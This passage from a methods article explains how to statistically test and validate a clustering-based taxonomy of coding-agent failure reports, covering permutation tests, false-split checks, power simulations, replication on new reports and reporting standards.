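Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, describe a better way to extrapolate, developed for tests that rearrange labels at random. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians designed for tails, to only the most extreme simulated values. The p-value is the share of simulations beyond a threshold, multiplied by the fitted probability that a value beyond that threshold is at least as extreme as the observed one. But the fitted distribution sometimes has an end point, and an observed value past it gets a p-value of zero again. Peschel and colleagues prevent this by forcing the end point beyond the observed value.

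The result still depends on how many simulations the fit uses. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* reports that with too few simulations, the extrapolated p-values are too large if the fit includes the observed value and too small if it leaves it out. For 500 reports, the developer can run 9,999 simulations instead of extrapolating.

### Checking for false splits

The theory behind the cutoffs assumes valid p-values, and real embeddings may not meet the conditions for them. The developer can measure the error rate by running the whole procedure on data that resemble the embeddings but contain no groups:

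1. Join the three vectors for each report end to end, and estimate the covariance of the joined vectors.
2. Draw 500 new vectors from a Gaussian with that covariance.
3. Multiply each new vector by a random factor, chosen so that the distances from the centre vary as widely as in the real data.
4. Cut the vectors back into three parts, build the three trees and test them with the planned cutoffs.
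5. Repeat this 200 times, and count the data sets in which any split in any tree passes.

Joining the vectors matters because the three embeddings describe the same reports, so their trees tend to contain the same errors. The third step reproduces heavy tails. Reports from the same task would also need a shared centre, as answers to the same prompt do.

At a true error rate of 5%, about 10 of the 200 data sets would contain a false split, and the chance of 17 or more would be about 2%. Suppose the developer finds false splits in 31. Most of them separate a few extreme vectors from the rest, and a Gaussian null almost never contains such vectors. The developer switches to a null with the same heavy tails as the embeddings, repeats the check on newly simulated data and finds false splits in 8 data sets. The developer should finish these checks before seeing any p-values for the real trees,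 because choosing between nulls by their results would add tests to the family.

This check covers only the kinds of data that the developer simulates. Embeddings that lie along a curve could still produce false splits, so a simulation with curved data is worth adding. The check also starts from the embeddings, so it can't detect groups created by the stock phrases of the model that wrote the descriptions. To look for those groups, the developer can have the model describe 500 successful runs in the same way, then cluster those descriptions.

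### Measuring what the test can miss

With the corrected null and 9,999 simulations per node, the root of the preferred tree has a p-value of 0.0001 and the branch of 200 reports has 0.0031, so both pass. The branches of 300, 140 and 60 reports have p-values of 0.21, 0.38 and 0.014, and all three fail, although the branch of 60 would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05. The result is the three groups that the developer hoped for, but it is not yet clear whether each is really a single group.

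To interpret the three failures, the developer plants groups in simulated data and counts how often the test finds them. The planted data should have as many items as the node and the same spread as the real vectors, and the test should use the node's own cutoff. The distances below are in standard deviations within a group:

| Node | Planted groups | Found at a distance of 6 | At 8 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
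| 300 reports | 150 and 150 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 reports | 270 and 30 | 3% | 41% | 93% |
| 60 reports | 30 and 30 | 0% | 24% | 91% |
| 60 reports | 54 and 6 | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The 300 reports therefore probably don't consist of two equal groups six or more standard deviations apart, but they could easily contain a group of 30 that far from the rest. The test rules out very little for the 60 reports, and the developer should say that the test could not determine whether they divide further.

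Published simulations are a poor substitute for this check because power depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Kimes and colleagues simulated two groups of 50 points in two dimensions, and SHC found exactly two groups in 77 of 100 runs when they were 3 units apart and in 99 when they were 4 apart. In 1,000 dimensions, SHC needed a distance of 8 to do as well, and at 6 it found exactly two groups in only one run. Doubling the size of the groups raised that count from 1 to 57.

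Rules of thumb from other methods can also mislead because those methods may define detection differently. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, recommend 20 to 30 items per group and find that k-means detects groups reliably once their centres are four standard deviations apart, or at least five if one group has only a tenth of the items. But they count groups as detected when the silhouette reaches 0.5, rather than using a significance test. For two equal groups three standard deviations apart, their detection rate falls from 58% with 10 items to 22% with 160. The silhouette for such groups is usually below 0.5, and a larger sample measures it more precisely, so it is less likely to reach 0.5 by chance. A test based on simulated data would normally gain power from the extra items.

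### Confirming the groups on new reports

The tests so far concern the shape of the embeddings. To find out whether the groups correspond to different causes, the developer needs new reports and an outcome that was not used in the clustering.

Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, distinguish two ways to use new data. The first is to run the same method again and see whether similar groups appear. The second is to assign the new items to the original groups and see whether the groups still have the properties claimed for them. The second suits a taxonomy that people will use to classify new cases. The assignment rule should match the clustering algorithm as closely as possible, so for k-means each new item goes to the group with the nearest centre. They cite a study that grouped breast cancer patients by their genes and then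 assigned a second set of patients to the same groups. Survival differed between the groups in much the same way in both sets of patients.

Suppose another 500 reports arrive the next month. The developer keeps the describing prompt, the embedding model and the group centres fixed, and assigns each new report to the nearest centre. This puts 190 reports in the branch for broken instructions, 54 of them in the group for prohibitions, and the other 310 elsewhere. Comparing the embeddings of the new groups would be pointless, since the developer used those embeddings to assign the reports.

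The developer has written down two predictions in advance. If the agent breaks instructions because they are too far back in its context, repeating the instruction just before the last step should prevent more failures in this branch than elsewhere. And if prohibitions fail for a different reason, because they conflict with the task, the reminder should help less in that group. Some failures disappear whenever the agent tries again, so the developer reruns every task but adds the reminder to only a random half of the tasks in each group. (For failures outside the branch, the reminder repeats the user's main instruction.)

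| Group | Succeeded with reminder | Succeeded without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instructions | 57 of 95 (60%) | 19 of 95 (20%) | 40 points |
| All other failures | 37 of 155 (24%) | 31 of 155 (20%) | 4 points |
| Prohibitions only | 15 of 27 (56%) | 5 of 27 (19%) | 37 points |
| Other broken instructions | 42 of 68 (62%) | 14 of 68 (21%) | 41 points |

The results support the first prediction. The reminder's effect is 36 points larger for broken instructions than for other failures, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors that remains significant after correcting for two tests. The results don't support the second prediction, since the reminder helps only 4 points less with prohibitions, with a 95% interval from 32 points less to 24 points more.

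Such a test is independent only if the new reports did not influence any of the earlier choices. Ullmann and colleagues find that many studies break this rule, for example by choosing the method on the complete data set and splitting it afterwards. A researcher who cannot collect new data should set aside part of the original data at the start, usually half. In the example, that would leave 250 reports for building the tree and reduce statistical power at every node.

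Ullmann and colleagues also argue that validation has no simple pass or fail. Results will usually be slightly worse on new data, because the groups were chosen for looking good on the original data. A prediction with a stated size, such as an effect at least 20 points larger, is easier to judge than a general prediction that the groups will "replicate".

### When the split and the prediction disagree

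The group of prohibitions passed the test for a split but failed its prediction. The developer can still conclude that the descriptions of broken instructions do not form a single cloud of the kind the null describes, but has not shown that prohibitions fail for a separate reason. The embedding may separate them because their descriptions contain words such as "forbidden" and "not allowed". The reasons may also differ in a way that testing reminders does not detect, and with only 54 new cases, a moderate difference could have been missed. Until another prediction succeeds, the safer taxonomy has one category for broken instructions, with a note that the descriptions fall into two groups.

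A category can also be useful without evidence that it is a distinct kind of failure. Suppose the root had failed its test with a p-value of 0.2, but the reminder had worked as in the table. The developer could still use the category, because a rule fixed in advance picks out new failures that a reminder often prevents, but would have no evidence of two distinct kinds of failure. The agent may lose instructions gradually as a task gets longer, in which case the boundary between the groups is arbitrary. The two luminal subtypes of breast cancer are in the same position.

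Plotting the reminder's effect against each report's distance from the boundary would help tell these apart. A steady rise across the boundary would suggest that a score describes the failures better than a category does. The developer should also check whether something simpler, such as task length, predicts the reminder's effect equally well, in which case the clustering has added nothing.

If both the split and the prediction fail, the conclusion depends on the power of each test. A negative result is reasonable evidence against groups like the planted ones if the test would have found those 90% of the time, but it is inconclusive if the test would have found them only 24% of the time.

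### What to publish, and what it costs

A paper that presents a tested taxonomy should state:

- where the items came from, how many are independent, and whether anyone selected them by searching for failures
- every embedding model, layer, distance, number of groups and seed that the researchers tried, and how they corrected for the choice
- the null hypothesis and the settings of the test, which for the sigclust package, according to R Documentation, include the number of simulations, the number of steps in the 2-means clustering, the eigenvalue estimate and whether the labels came from 2-means
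- the cutoff, exact p-value and effect size at every node tested, including those that failed
- the rate of false splits in data without groups, and the size and separation of the groups that the test could have found
- the predictions made for new data, and the results of all of them.

Testing 500 reports takes modest computing time. Kimes and colleagues reported in 2014 that 100 simulations with 1,000 dimensions took 12 seconds for 50 items, 26 seconds for 100 and 64 seconds for 200. Extending that trend gives about 2 seconds per simulated tree of 500 items. Current computers are faster, and the simulations can run in parallel.

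| Step | Work in the example | Time at 2014 speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one tree | 9,999 simulations at each of five nodes | 12 hours |
| Checking for false splits | 200 data sets, three trees each, 999 simulations per root | 330 hours |
| Measuring power, 60 reports | 100 planted data sets per setting, 999 simulations each | 4 hours per setting |
| Measuring power, 300 reports | The same | 30 hours per setting |
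| Assigning new reports | 500 distance comparisons | Under a second |
| Testing the predictions | 500 new runs of the coding agent | Depends on the agent |

Stopping early saves most of the time in the second row. With 999 simulations, a root can no longer pass once 16 simulated indices are as low as the observed one, so the program can stop there without changing the decision. When there are no groups, it stops after about 80 simulations on average, which reduces the 330 hours to fewer than 30. The new runs of the agent may well cost more than all the statistics, but they are the only step that tests the explanation behind a category.
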